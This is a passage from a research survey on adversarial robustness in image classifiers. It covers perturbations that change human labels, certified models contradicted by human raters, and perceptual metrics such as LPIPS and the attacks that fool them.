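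Most robust models are still far from the estimated human limit. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy models lose when trained for robustness, covers CIFAR-10 models with robust accuracies of 27% to 64% at 8/255. If about 7% of the attacked pictures are invalid, they explain only a small part of such a model's failures. They make up a larger share of the failures of the strongest models, and a model that always gave the same labels as people would fail only on pictures whose label had changed.

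Invalid pictures can also appear during adversarial training, which uses weaker attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training attack that makes a picture labelled "horse" look like a dog, a horse or something in between, but they did not measure how common such pictures are. Training a model to answer "horse" for them could teach it excessive invariance.

### Later evidence

One observation suggests that other strong models may also make mistakes that people share. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) attacked a classifier that processes a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its internal layers. One attack at 8/255 changed the classifier's label from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". Fort showed the two pictures to a lecture audience with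 a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the new labels.

This was a demonstration with two selected pictures, no reported vote count and a limited set of answers. Fort writes that attacks on this classifier "not infrequently" affected people in similar ways, but did not measure how often. The note mainly corrects an error in another team's attack on the same kind of classifier. That team's program was supposed to stay within 8/255, but it started each round from the previous round's altered picture instead of the original, so the change could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. Researchers who study whether small perturbations change what people see should therefore measure how much the finished pictures differ from the originals.

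*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a replication of the ImageNet experiment, and shares two authors with it. It tested the opposite effect, using robust networks to make animals easier to recognise. The researchers pushed each photograph towards its own class, and 62 people then saw it for 17 ms and chose among 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on unaltered photographs to 84% with perturbations of ℓ2 size 20. Perturbations from an ordinary network had a negligible effect, as in the earlier study.

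A robust vision transformer worked about as well as ResNet-50, so the effect does not depend on one type of network. Common filters that adjust contrast and lighting did not significantly improve accuracy, even though they changed the pictures more. The study supports the original finding, but it is not an independent replication because the two research teams overlapped.

### Did people make mistakes, or did the pictures change?

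Gaziv and colleagues conclude that human vision has "bugs" that earlier experiments missed. They describe "wormholes", small changes to a photograph of one animal that make people see a very different one. Alternatively, the perturbations may have added a new animal to the picture, and people correctly reported what they saw.

The main evidence for a weakness in human vision is that people barely react to random changes of size 30, while a chosen change of the same size can make a dog look like a crab. But people's tolerance of noise is very weak evidence about how they should react to the chosen change, which is almost 400 times as large in the direction that matters. A random change in a space of 150,528 dimensions is spread over all of them, so it typically moves the picture by only 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.08 along any one direction. The chosen change moves it by the full 30 along a single direction.

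The blended photographs are a better comparison because they also move towards another class. A change of size 30 covers about 23% of the typical distance between two photographs, and the blends did not make people choose the new class. However, a blend uses much of its limit on the other photograph's background, lighting and position, while a robust network can use the whole limit on features that identify the animal.

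A second experiment by Talbot and colleagues, which taught beginners to tell four similar species of moth apart, also supports the view that the pictures changed. One group trained partly on photographs that a robust network had pushed towards the correct species, while a control group saw only unaltered ones. The first group then identified 58% of new, unaltered photographs correctly and the control group 47%, compared with 25% for guessing. If the network's changes had only exploited a flaw in human vision, they should not have helped people recognise real moths. The network apparently strengthened features that real moths have, such as wing spots, although it may also have removed distracting details.

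The two explanations can both be partly right. Gaziv and colleagues showed that people's category boundaries lie closer to ordinary photographs, in some directions, than researchers had assumed. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether the correct answer is what was photographed or what the altered picture shows. The same was true of the perturbed cat that looked like a dog even on long inspection.

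Robustness benchmarks need labels from people who are not rushed. By that standard, the deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures have changed class, as far as three raters can establish, so a model that gives the new label has not made a mistake. The ambiguous pictures no longer have a clear label, so neither answer should count. For the ImageNet pictures, a real change of class is the more likely explanation, but confirming it would take labels from people with unlimited time.

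An individual's vision could still have weaknesses that others don't share. Perturbations that exploit them are hard to find because nobody can compute an attack from a person's brain. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) approximated this by training networks to predict individual participants' answers. They used pairs of these networks to try to generate handwritten digits that two particular people would read differently, and succeeded more often than a random baseline. But the digits were new and had no clear original label, so the disagreements don't show which person, if either, was wrong.

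## Certified models that human judges contradict

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for every picture within the perturbation limit, but not that the answer is correct. Human experiments are still needed to check whether the alterations change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues showed people altered digits that lay within the certified limit of a digit classifier. On one set of these digits, the classifier agreed with them only 12% of the time.

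### Two failures within one limit

Tramèr and colleagues define two ways for a model to fail. In both, the model f labels a picture x correctly, so f(x) = O(x), where O is the labelling oracle. An attacker then changes x into x\*, with ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.

- In a sensitivity failure, the model changes its answer: f(x\*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same.
- In a case of excessive invariance, the model keeps its answer, f(x\*) = f(x), although the correct answer is now another class: O(x\*) ≠ O(x) and O(x\*) ≠ ⊥.

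The condition O(x\*) ≠ ⊥ excludes pictures that the change has merely ruined.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced examples of this kind without limiting the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because the attack is trivial without one. Given a picture of an 8, an attacker could present any ordinary digit that the model misreads as an 8.

A model can avoid every sensitivity failure and still be useless. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every picture. A more realistic classifier turns each pixel fully black or fully white before reading the digit. This step makes the classifier immune to most small changes in brightness, but it also erases faint grey strokes that turn a 1 into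 a 4 for a human reader.

Jacobsen and colleagues also show how ignoring a few coordinates can cause both failures. Their classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. It measures the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates, and it is still right on nearly all ordinary test points. By changing only the ten ignored coordinates, an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one while the classifier still labels it "inner". An attacker can also slide a point along the outer sphere until much of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then wrongly switches to "inner". A test for sensitivity failures would find nothing wrong on the inner sphere, nor would a test for excessive invariance on the outer one.

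### Why no perturbation limit rules out both failures

A distance d is aligned with the oracle if pictures with the same label are always closer together than pictures with different labels. Formally, for any picture x, any x₁ with the same label and any x₂ with a different one,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

A single exception makes the distance misaligned with human judgment, and the usual norms have many. Jacobsen and colleagues removed a tennis ball from an ImageNet photograph, leaving a strawberry as the only object. This change had an ℓ2 size of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photograph had a size of 24.3.

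A drawing can show the consequence. Each point in it is a picture, and a shaded region contains everything people call a 3, including the picture x. The region's edge is 2 cm to the right of x, and x₂, a 5, is just beyond it. The region extends much farther to the left, where x₁, another 3, is 6 cm from x. A model that is robust within ε of x must classify every picture inside a circle of radius ε around x as a 3.

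No circle around x includes x₁ but leaves out x₂. If the radius is less than 2 cm, the circle contains only 3s but excludes x₁, so the model may misclassify x₁ even though the change from x to x₁ is harmless. If the radius is large enough to reach x₂, the model must classify x₂, a 5, as a 3, which is excessive invariance.

A large limit is the more serious problem for a robustness claim, because it forces a robust model to be wrong about x₂. A small limit only allows the model to be wrong about x₁, and the model may still get x₁ right.

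An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for digits, someone could keep one example of each digit from 0 to 9 and give any new picture the label of the closest example. By the definition of alignment, the example with the correct label is always closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour classifier would never make a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 for two pictures with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

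A valid robustness test is still possible despite this result. It requires only that no picture within ε of x has a different label. Alignment is a stronger condition: if x is a 3, every other 3, in any handwriting and position, must be closer to x than every picture of something else. The ℓ∞ norm is badly misaligned, but a limit of 1/255 probably meets the weaker condition for clear photographs.

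### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used the MNIST digits because no other vision dataset had models that resisted large perturbations. Their attack does not use any particular model, so the researchers could test many models on one set of human labels. The version for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Collect the training digits of every other class, and make copies of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%.
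3. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example, it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Use an image-generating network to score how plausible each candidate is as a digit of the new class, and choose one that changes few pixels.

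The last three steps remove changes that make the picture more like that particular 3 but don't help turn the 8 into a 3. They halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

The simpler ℓ∞ version moves each pixel by at most ε towards a target digit from a class that suits the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. At ε = 0.4, a person can draw a new stroke on a black background at 40% of full brightness and dim an existing white stroke to 60%.

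Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label different from the original. All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so untidy handwriting does not explain the changed labels.

| Attack | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% |
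| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The gap between 37% and 88% at the same limit shows how weak the automated attack is. The true share of digits that can change class within this limit may be even higher than 88%, because one person's failed attempt does not prove that a digit can't be changed. But with only 50 digits, sampling error alone gives a range of about 76% to 95%.

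### What the proof still proves

The certified classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2019) has a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 digits from their automated attack at that limit, whether or not people's labels had changed. It gave the original label on 96% of them but matched people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It matched people's labels on 12% of the hand-made digits.

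Tramèr and colleagues describe the 12% as no better than chance. It is more telling that the certified classifier did no better on these pictures than a program that repeats each digit's original label regardless of how the picture was altered. The attacks changed 37% and 88% of the labels, so such a program would match people's labels on about 63% and 12% of the digits.

The experiment does not reveal an error in the proof, which still establishes the following for at least 87% of the test digits:

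f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

Here y is the digit's original label. The 96% is consistent with this, and the classifier's robust accuracy is still at least 87%. But the answers are all correct only if O(x′) = y for every such x′, and the raters showed that O(x′) ≠ y for most of the digits altered by hand.

If a classifier provably answers "3" for every picture within the limit, and people read one of those pictures as a 5, the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong about that picture. The picture also refutes, for the original digit, the premise that people would give every picture within the limit the same label. Testing pictures on which people agree with the original label cannot prove the premise, because the limit covers far more pictures than anyone could check.

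The 12% is also a generous estimate of how often the classifier would match people on every picture within the limit, because each hand-made digit tests only one altered picture and the classifier might fail on others.

Tramèr and colleagues found similar conflicts in models without certificates. The table compares three models at ε = 0.4. The last column covers only digits that people labeled differently after the automated attack.

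| Model | Keeps the original label under a standard attack | Gives people's new label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust model that makes pixels black or white | 60% | 8% |

Some of this pattern follows from the definitions, since a model that keeps the old label on a picture can't also give the new one. Comparing models trained at different limits is more informative, because it shows that excessive invariance can extend further beyond the training limit than robustness does. A model trained at ε = 0.2 kept the original label only 6% of the time under a standard attack at 0.3. On digits altered by 0.3 or more that people now labeled differently, it still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

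### How a dataset can reward the wrong rule

It may seem strange that a model can ignore what makes a 3 a 3 and still do well on new test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a toy model. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input's first feature is x₁ = z/2, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability

(1 + 1/k) / 2

and −z otherwise. The toy model also has many weaker features and a few labelling errors, which don't matter here.

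In the real world, k is large. If k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But people who build datasets tend to remove odd cases, which makes irrelevant features look more informative than they are. The toy model represents this by lowering k almost to 1. If k = 1.02, x₂ matches z 99% of the time.

Suppose a benchmark uses the cleaned data and a limit of ε = 0.99. An attacker can reverse the sign of x₁, which is 0.5 from zero, but not the sign of x₂, which is 1 from zero.

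| Rule | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 | Correct for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the sign of x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Answer with the sign of x₂ | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The benchmark gives the correct rule the worst possible score and the wrong rule a nearly perfect one. More test data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that in MNIST the number of pixels brighter than one half may work like x₂. In handwriting generally, this number is probably a weak predictor of whether a digit is an 8. In MNIST, where the digits are centred and straightened, it is fairly predictive and robust to perturbations of 0.4. The data also contain almost nothing to correct a model that relies on such features. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so two digits of different classes almost always differ in at least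 one pixel by close to the full range. Regions of radius 0.4 around them therefore do not overlap, and a model can give a constant answer in each region without contradicting any training label.

### Smaller limits, more varied training and real photographs

The simplest remedy is to choose a smaller ε. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend choosing ε carefully, but they found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so an ε that is safe for one pair may be too large for another.

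Tramèr and colleagues object that even models trained at limits below 0.1 did worse on their altered digits than an ordinary network. This is a good reason to doubt that training at a small limit makes a model more human-like in general. But it does not count against a certificate at 0.1, because the altered digits were 0.3 or 0.4 away from the originals. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes in a "same-label" setting, calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps with much larger ones.

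Another remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures to teach a model which changes don't matter. In the toy model, randomising x₂ during training would force the classifier to use x₁. For the digits, Tramèr and colleagues trained models against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each picture before adding a perturbation. These models agreed with people more often than models trained without these changes, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

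Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained models on the label-changing digits. They generated 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. When they retrained an ordinary model using the algorithm's own labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. When they used the human labels instead, it fell to 95.0%. The algorithm's labels probably did more harm because the algorithm often fails to change which digit people see.

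Rauter and colleagues got the best balance by training on both kinds of altered digit at once. Their model kept the right label on 79% of digits with standard perturbations at ε = 0.3 and matched people on 71% of hand-made label-changing digits. A model trained only on standard perturbations scored about ten points higher on the first test (88.9%) and thirteen points lower on the second (57.9%). These differences are rough because each score comes from only 100 test digits. An ordinary model still did best on the label-changing digits, at 80%.

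The strongest reason for caution is that the contradicted certificate is for handwritten digits. Its limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, and a few strokes can change a digit's class. Tramèr and colleagues admit that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but they expect the same conflict with photographs once models can resist larger changes. They cite studies in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain and perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. These limits are two to four times the usual ones for those datasets, although some researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 models to resist 32/255.

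The best evidence at the usual CIFAR-10 limit comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who found that raters could no longer recognise the original class in about 7% of attacked pictures. A certificate at that limit would therefore probably conflict with people's labels much less often than the digit certificate does. However, those pictures were made to fool one model, and an attacker trying to change people's labels, as the hand editor did with the digits, would presumably succeed more often.

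### Certification research in 2025 and 2026

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate gives a safe distance to the nearest picture the model would label differently, which is not always an adversarial example. That picture may really belong to another class. The starting picture may also be adversarial already, in which case the certificate protects a wrong answer. Researchers avoid this second problem in academic tests because they know each starting picture's true label, but someone using the model does not.

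Cullen and colleagues conclude that talk of guarantees may provide more "security theater" than security. They consider the objection that partial protection is still worth having, and reply that users are likely to overestimate that protection. The objection has some force, because a certificate does rule out a successful attack if the model labels the original picture correctly and the attacker can make only small, label-preserving changes.

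*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed for certification, explains that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer while the model is in use, and that no current approach comes close.

Brau and colleagues also describe a certificate that failed for an unrelated reason. A team that checked the program behind one certification method found errors that let it certify a model on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at ε = 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that limit. Zhang and colleagues' certificate, by contrast, is mathematically correct, so checking the program more carefully would not resolve its conflict with the raters.

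Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, relax the assumption that each picture has one certain label. A photograph that looks like a cat, for example, could show a dog from behind. When classes overlap like this, even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes, and requiring it to give the same answer for all slightly perturbed versions of a picture adds more. Zhang and Sun calculate that no model can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 62.84% that existing methods had reached by 2023. The maximum falls as the perturbation limit grows. They derive this maximum from the distribution of the data, so it does not show which pictures people would relabel.

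Others replace the pixel norm with changes that have a meaning. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) represents a gradual change, such as one in an object's appearance, as a path through the model's internal representation of pictures. If φ is the extent of the change, the model's preference for one label over another is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C depend on the picture and the two labels. The prediction can change only where this expression equals zero for some pair of labels, so the method can calculate how far the change can go before the model's answer switches. It still cannot tell whether the correct answer should have switched earlier.

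*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) faces the same difficulty with models that first identify concepts in a picture and then use them to choose a class. It alters pictures with an image generator and counts how often the identified concepts change. The paper acknowledges that this count includes both real changes that the generator made and mistakes by the model. Separating them would require an independent label for each new picture.

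The problem also arises for text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses certificates for detectors of harmful requests. When an attacker can add text to the end of a request, one earlier method gives a certified radius of either zero or infinity. The paper warns that an infinite radius can mislead, because even a short addition may change what the request means. For example, someone could follow a dangerous question with "Explain why you should not answer this." A detector that provably gives the same answer whatever text follows the question would have to flag this request too.

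## Perceptual metrics as substitutes for human judges

People can check only a small sample of the altered images that a perturbation limit allows, so researchers have tried to replace human judges with a perceptual metric, a formula or trained network that estimates how different two images look to people. The best-known metric, LPIPS, predicts human similarity judgments better than pixel norms do. But two images can look similar and still have different correct labels, and an attacker can fool the metric.

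### Why an attack cannot wait for human answers

If an attack tries 100 altered versions of each of 10,000 test pictures, checking them all would take a million human judgments. People spent about three seconds on each comparison in the study that introduced LPIPS, so one person would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check one attack on one model. Adversarial training needs even more comparisons because it repeats the search on every training picture, usually many times.

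People also can't give an attack all the information it needs. To choose its next step, an attack usually calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the image's distance from the original. No viewer could report these effects, but a formula gives them for every pixel at once. Pixel norms are quick to calculate too, but they are a poor guide to what people notice.

### How LPIPS calculates a distance

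Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, which stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares how a neural network responds to two pictures:

1. Run both pictures through a trained network, such as the image classifier AlexNet, and record the outputs of several layers, called activations. Each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each one. Each number belongs to a channel, which responds to a particular feature, such as an edge at a certain angle.
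2. At every position, divide the list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares). After this normalisation, only the mix of features counts and not their overall strength.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's and multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight.
4. Square the results, add them up, and average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add the layers together. Averaging them would rank pairs of pictures in the same order.

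As a formula, the distance between pictures x and x₀ is

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ(h,𝓌) − ŷ₀ₗ(h,𝓌)) ‖²

Here l is a layer whose grid has Hₗ × Wₗ positions, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the normalised lists at position (h, 𝓌), wₗ holds the layer's weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with activations (3, 4) for one picture and (4, 3) for the other. Both vectors have length 5, so normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. With both weights equal to 1, the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Lowering the second weight to 0.5 halves that channel's difference before squaring, so the distance falls to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the layer had a second position with identical activations for both pictures, averaging over positions would halve either distance.

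### The human judgments behind LPIPS

Only the weights in LPIPS come from human similarity judgments. Zhang and colleagues cut 64 × 64 pixel patches from photographs and distorted each patch in two ways, for example by blurring it, adding noise or shifting it. Participants on Mechanical Turk chose the distorted patch that was closer to the original. The dataset, BAPPS, contains about 484,000 of these forced choices, of which about 134,500 use the output of real programs for tasks such as sharpening or colouring pictures. Each comparison received two judgments in the training set and five in the test set.

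The researchers used image patches because nobody could collect enough judgments to cover the far larger range of whole images. They also wanted people to judge low-level appearance rather than subject matter.

Choosing the closer patch is partly subjective, since one person may attend to colour and another to sharpness. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a task with a correct answer. Participants saw an original patch and a distorted one for a second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. The researchers collected three answers for each of 9,600 pairs. Metrics that did well on one task generally did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

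The check was noisy. Among the pairs included to test attention, 80% were identical and the rest were obviously different, but participants answered "same" for only 70.4%. Even if participants caught every obvious difference, they must have called about 12% of the identical pairs different.

On average, two people agreed on the closer patch 73.9% of the time. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports that LPIPS with AlexNet matched 69.8% of the human answers and the ℓ2 norm matched 63.2%. In the one-third of comparisons where all five people agreed, LPIPS matched 92.4% and the ℓ2 norm 79.7%. LPIPS is clearly better, but it still chose the wrong patch in about one in thirteen of these unanimous comparisons.

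Training on human judgments contributed little to this advantage. On images produced by real programs, weights learned from the judgments raised agreement with people by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points over the same networks without them. Retraining a whole network on the judgments worked less well on these images than learning only the weights. Most of the agreement comes from features that networks learn for other tasks, and some networks trained without human labels did about as well as classifiers.

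### LPIPS as a perturbation limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS in place of a pixel norm. They start from the true perceptual distance d\*, meaning how different two pictures look to people, and a threshold below which people can't tell them apart. Since no one can calculate d\*, they substitute LPIPS. An altered picture x̃ counts as a successful attack on a classifier f if

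f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

where y is the original label. They take the square root of the LPIPS sum and leave out the learned weights, to avoid needing a dataset of human judgments. Their limit therefore contains no human similarity judgments at all, and its claim to represent human vision depends on a test they ran afterwards.

They also designed two attacks that work within this limit. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent repeatedly looks for the small step that most increases the classifier's error for a given change in the activations. If a step leaves the picture outside the limit, the attack moves it back. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack instead subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit and maximises

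L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The loss L is high when the classifier is wrong. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, which is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance outside it.

Perceptual adversarial training generates its training images with a faster version of the Lagrangian attack that skips the final correction, so some images exceed the distance limit. In one variant, LPIPS uses activations from the network being trained, so the distance measure changes as the network learns.

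To test whether LPIPS matches what people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of original and altered photographs. The altered photographs came from seven attacks at three strengths, including the two attacks designed for the LPIPS limit. The timing was the same as in the earlier same-or-different task, and participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with the share of its pictures that people called different.

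This is good evidence that LPIPS ranks whole attacks by how visible they are. However, the correlation is between averages, of which there were at most 21, and averages don't show errors on individual pictures. This matters because a perturbation limit has to work for each picture. The participants also never named what a photograph showed, so the study tested whether they noticed the perturbations, not how they would label the pictures.

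The training method did well against the attacks of its time. The table shows the share of unaltered pictures each model classified correctly, and the share it classified correctly under every one of several attacks. These were ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks, plus a JPEG compression attack for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, all attacks | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, all attacks |
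|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit | 86.8% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit | 85.0% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, LPIPS limit (best version) | 71.6% | 27.8% | 72.6% | 32.5% |

Laidlaw and colleagues had not trained the models in the last row on any of these attacks, yet on CIFAR-10 they did better than a model trained on all four, which reached 21.4%. This is because LPIPS gives similar distances to different kinds of change that people notice about equally, so a single LPIPS limit can cover them all, while a pixel norm gives them very different distances. But the models lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary images, and the Lagrangian attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust ones to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

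### What a similarity score leaves out

Even a metric that predicted human similarity judgments perfectly would allow a one-pixel change that turns a 6 into a 5. More similarity data can't fix this, because a distance that always agreed with people's labels would amount to a perfect classifier.

One experiment shows that training a metric on human similarity judgments can make it worse at recognising categories. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used metrics to detect pornographic photographs by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. This further training raised one metric's agreement with people from 90.6% to 95.3%, but lowered its detection rate from 92.2% to 85.0%. The metric also classified fewer harmless photographs correctly.

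Human judgments of BAPPS patches may not apply to whole pictures. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about twelve times the area of a patch, and people can recognise objects in it that they could not recognise in a fragment. LPIPS also averages over positions, so in any one layer a difference at 1% of the positions counts a hundredth as much as the same difference everywhere, even if that 1% contains the stroke that turns one digit into another.

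The study by Laidlaw and colleagues shows that LPIPS can work on whole photographs, at least for ranking attacks by visibility. LPIPS did less well in *JLD* (2026), which tests several metrics on 387,603 pairs of distorted photographs that people had rated clearly different in quality. A version of LPIPS agreed with the ratings on 82.9% of the pairs, barely more than the 81.2% for PSNR, a standard measure based on squared pixel differences. DISTS, a later network-based metric, reached 93.0%, and the new metric JLD reached 93.3%. The distortions also differ from those in BAPPS, so the move from patches to photographs may not be the only reason for LPIPS's low score.

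Attackers can also fool a network-based metric, as they can any other network. They can make it assign a large distance to a change that people barely notice, so a test based on the metric would wrongly leave out a harmless change. Or they can make it assign a small distance to two pictures that look quite different, so the test would include changes that may alter the label. The second error is worse for a robustness claim, just as a pixel limit that is too large is worse than one that is too small. Similarity scores for sentences also come from neural networks and raise the same concerns.

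### Attacks on LPIPS

Ghildyal and Liu attacked LPIPS on the 12,227 BAPPS comparisons where all five people had chosen the same patch as closer to the original. They slightly altered that patch to try to make the metric rank it as farther from the original than the other patch. Before the attacks, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people on 11,303 of the comparisons. An attack that changed each pixel by slightly less than 4/255 at most reversed 78% of those rankings, and an attack that changed a single pixel reversed 82%.

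Better agreement with people did not make metrics more resistant to attack. The small-change attack reversed only 24% of the ℓ2 norm's correct choices, although it predicts human choices much less accurately. Some newer metrics were more resistant. The same attack reversed 21% of DISTS's correct choices, but the single-pixel attack reversed 67%.

An attacker can fool a metric without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu shifted pixels slightly to make 2,726 patches that fooled LPIPS, then tried these patches on 18 other metrics and versions of LPIPS. Depending on the metric, the patches reversed between 2% and 31% of the choices it had originally got right. Adding small brightness changes raised this to between 10% and 43%.

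These results assume that people would still prefer the same patch after it was altered, but Ghildyal and Liu did not ask them. They inspected the patches themselves and cited the user study of the pixel-shifting attack, which tested realism rather than whether people could see a difference. The assumption is still plausible for most of the patches, because the changes were small and all five people had preferred the patch before it was altered.

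Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, attacked the LPIPS distance itself. With changes of up to 0.05 (about 13/255), they pushed nearly every photograph in a test set to an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. They take 0.5 as the point where people can see a difference, yet they call the changes nearly imperceptible. That description is doubtful, since Redgrave and Czajka found that people detected more than 80% of perturbed pictures even at 8/255. The high LPIPS distances may therefore have been correct, so the reversed choices are stronger evidence against the metric.

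### Metrics trained to resist attacks

R-LPIPS is LPIPS with adversarially trained weights. During training, an attack perturbs one of the two distorted patches, and the weights are adjusted so that the metric still predicts the human choice. On patches distorted by neural networks, R-LPIPS scored 83.0% without an attack, almost the same as LPIPS. Under an attack of up to 8/255 on one patch, it scored 75.2%, compared with 70.0% for LPIPS.

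This modest gain disappeared under a stronger attack. Croce and colleagues instead perturbed the original patch, which affects both comparisons at once, and ran the attack for 100 steps. With changes of only 4/255, R-LPIPS's score fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. Guessing would score about 50%, so under attack the metric gave the wrong answer nearly every time.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit new attacks on the CIFAR-10 models that Laidlaw's team had trained. The Lagrangian attack had reduced the best of those models to 9.8% accuracy, and the new version reduced it to 0.2%. They conclude that a better metric leads to stronger attacks. But both attacks had a limit of 0.5, and R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS to the same changes, so the new attack may simply have been allowed to change the pictures more. They show examples and call the changes invisible, but a fair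 comparison would set the limits so that people find the changes equally noticeable.

DreamSim, another metric from 2023, addresses the problem of patches by training on whole pictures. It joins the outputs of three large vision models into one list of numbers per picture and measures the angle between the lists for two pictures. Its training data, NIGHTS, contains human choices about computer-generated pictures that vary in properties such as pose, viewpoint, colour and the number of objects. DreamSim agrees with about 96% of these choices. However, most of these properties can change without changing the label. For example, a dog that turns its head is still a dog. DreamSim is also easy to attack, since changes with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 cut its agreement from 96.2% to 46.3%, and changes of size 2 cut it to 0.9%.

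Croce and colleagues built their robust metrics from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the metrics use the angle between two embeddings as the distance between the pictures. One of their training methods finds the perturbation that moves a picture's embedding farthest from the original model's embedding, then adjusts the network to reduce that movement. Another trains CLIP to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures correctly.

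Here, adversarial training made models more accurate on unaltered pictures, although it usually makes them less accurate. Before any training on human choices, one version of CLIP agreed with 87.2% of the choices in NIGHTS, and its robust counterpart agreed with 92.3%. Accuracy rose for every CLIP and DINO model reported in the main comparison, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that robust training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people.

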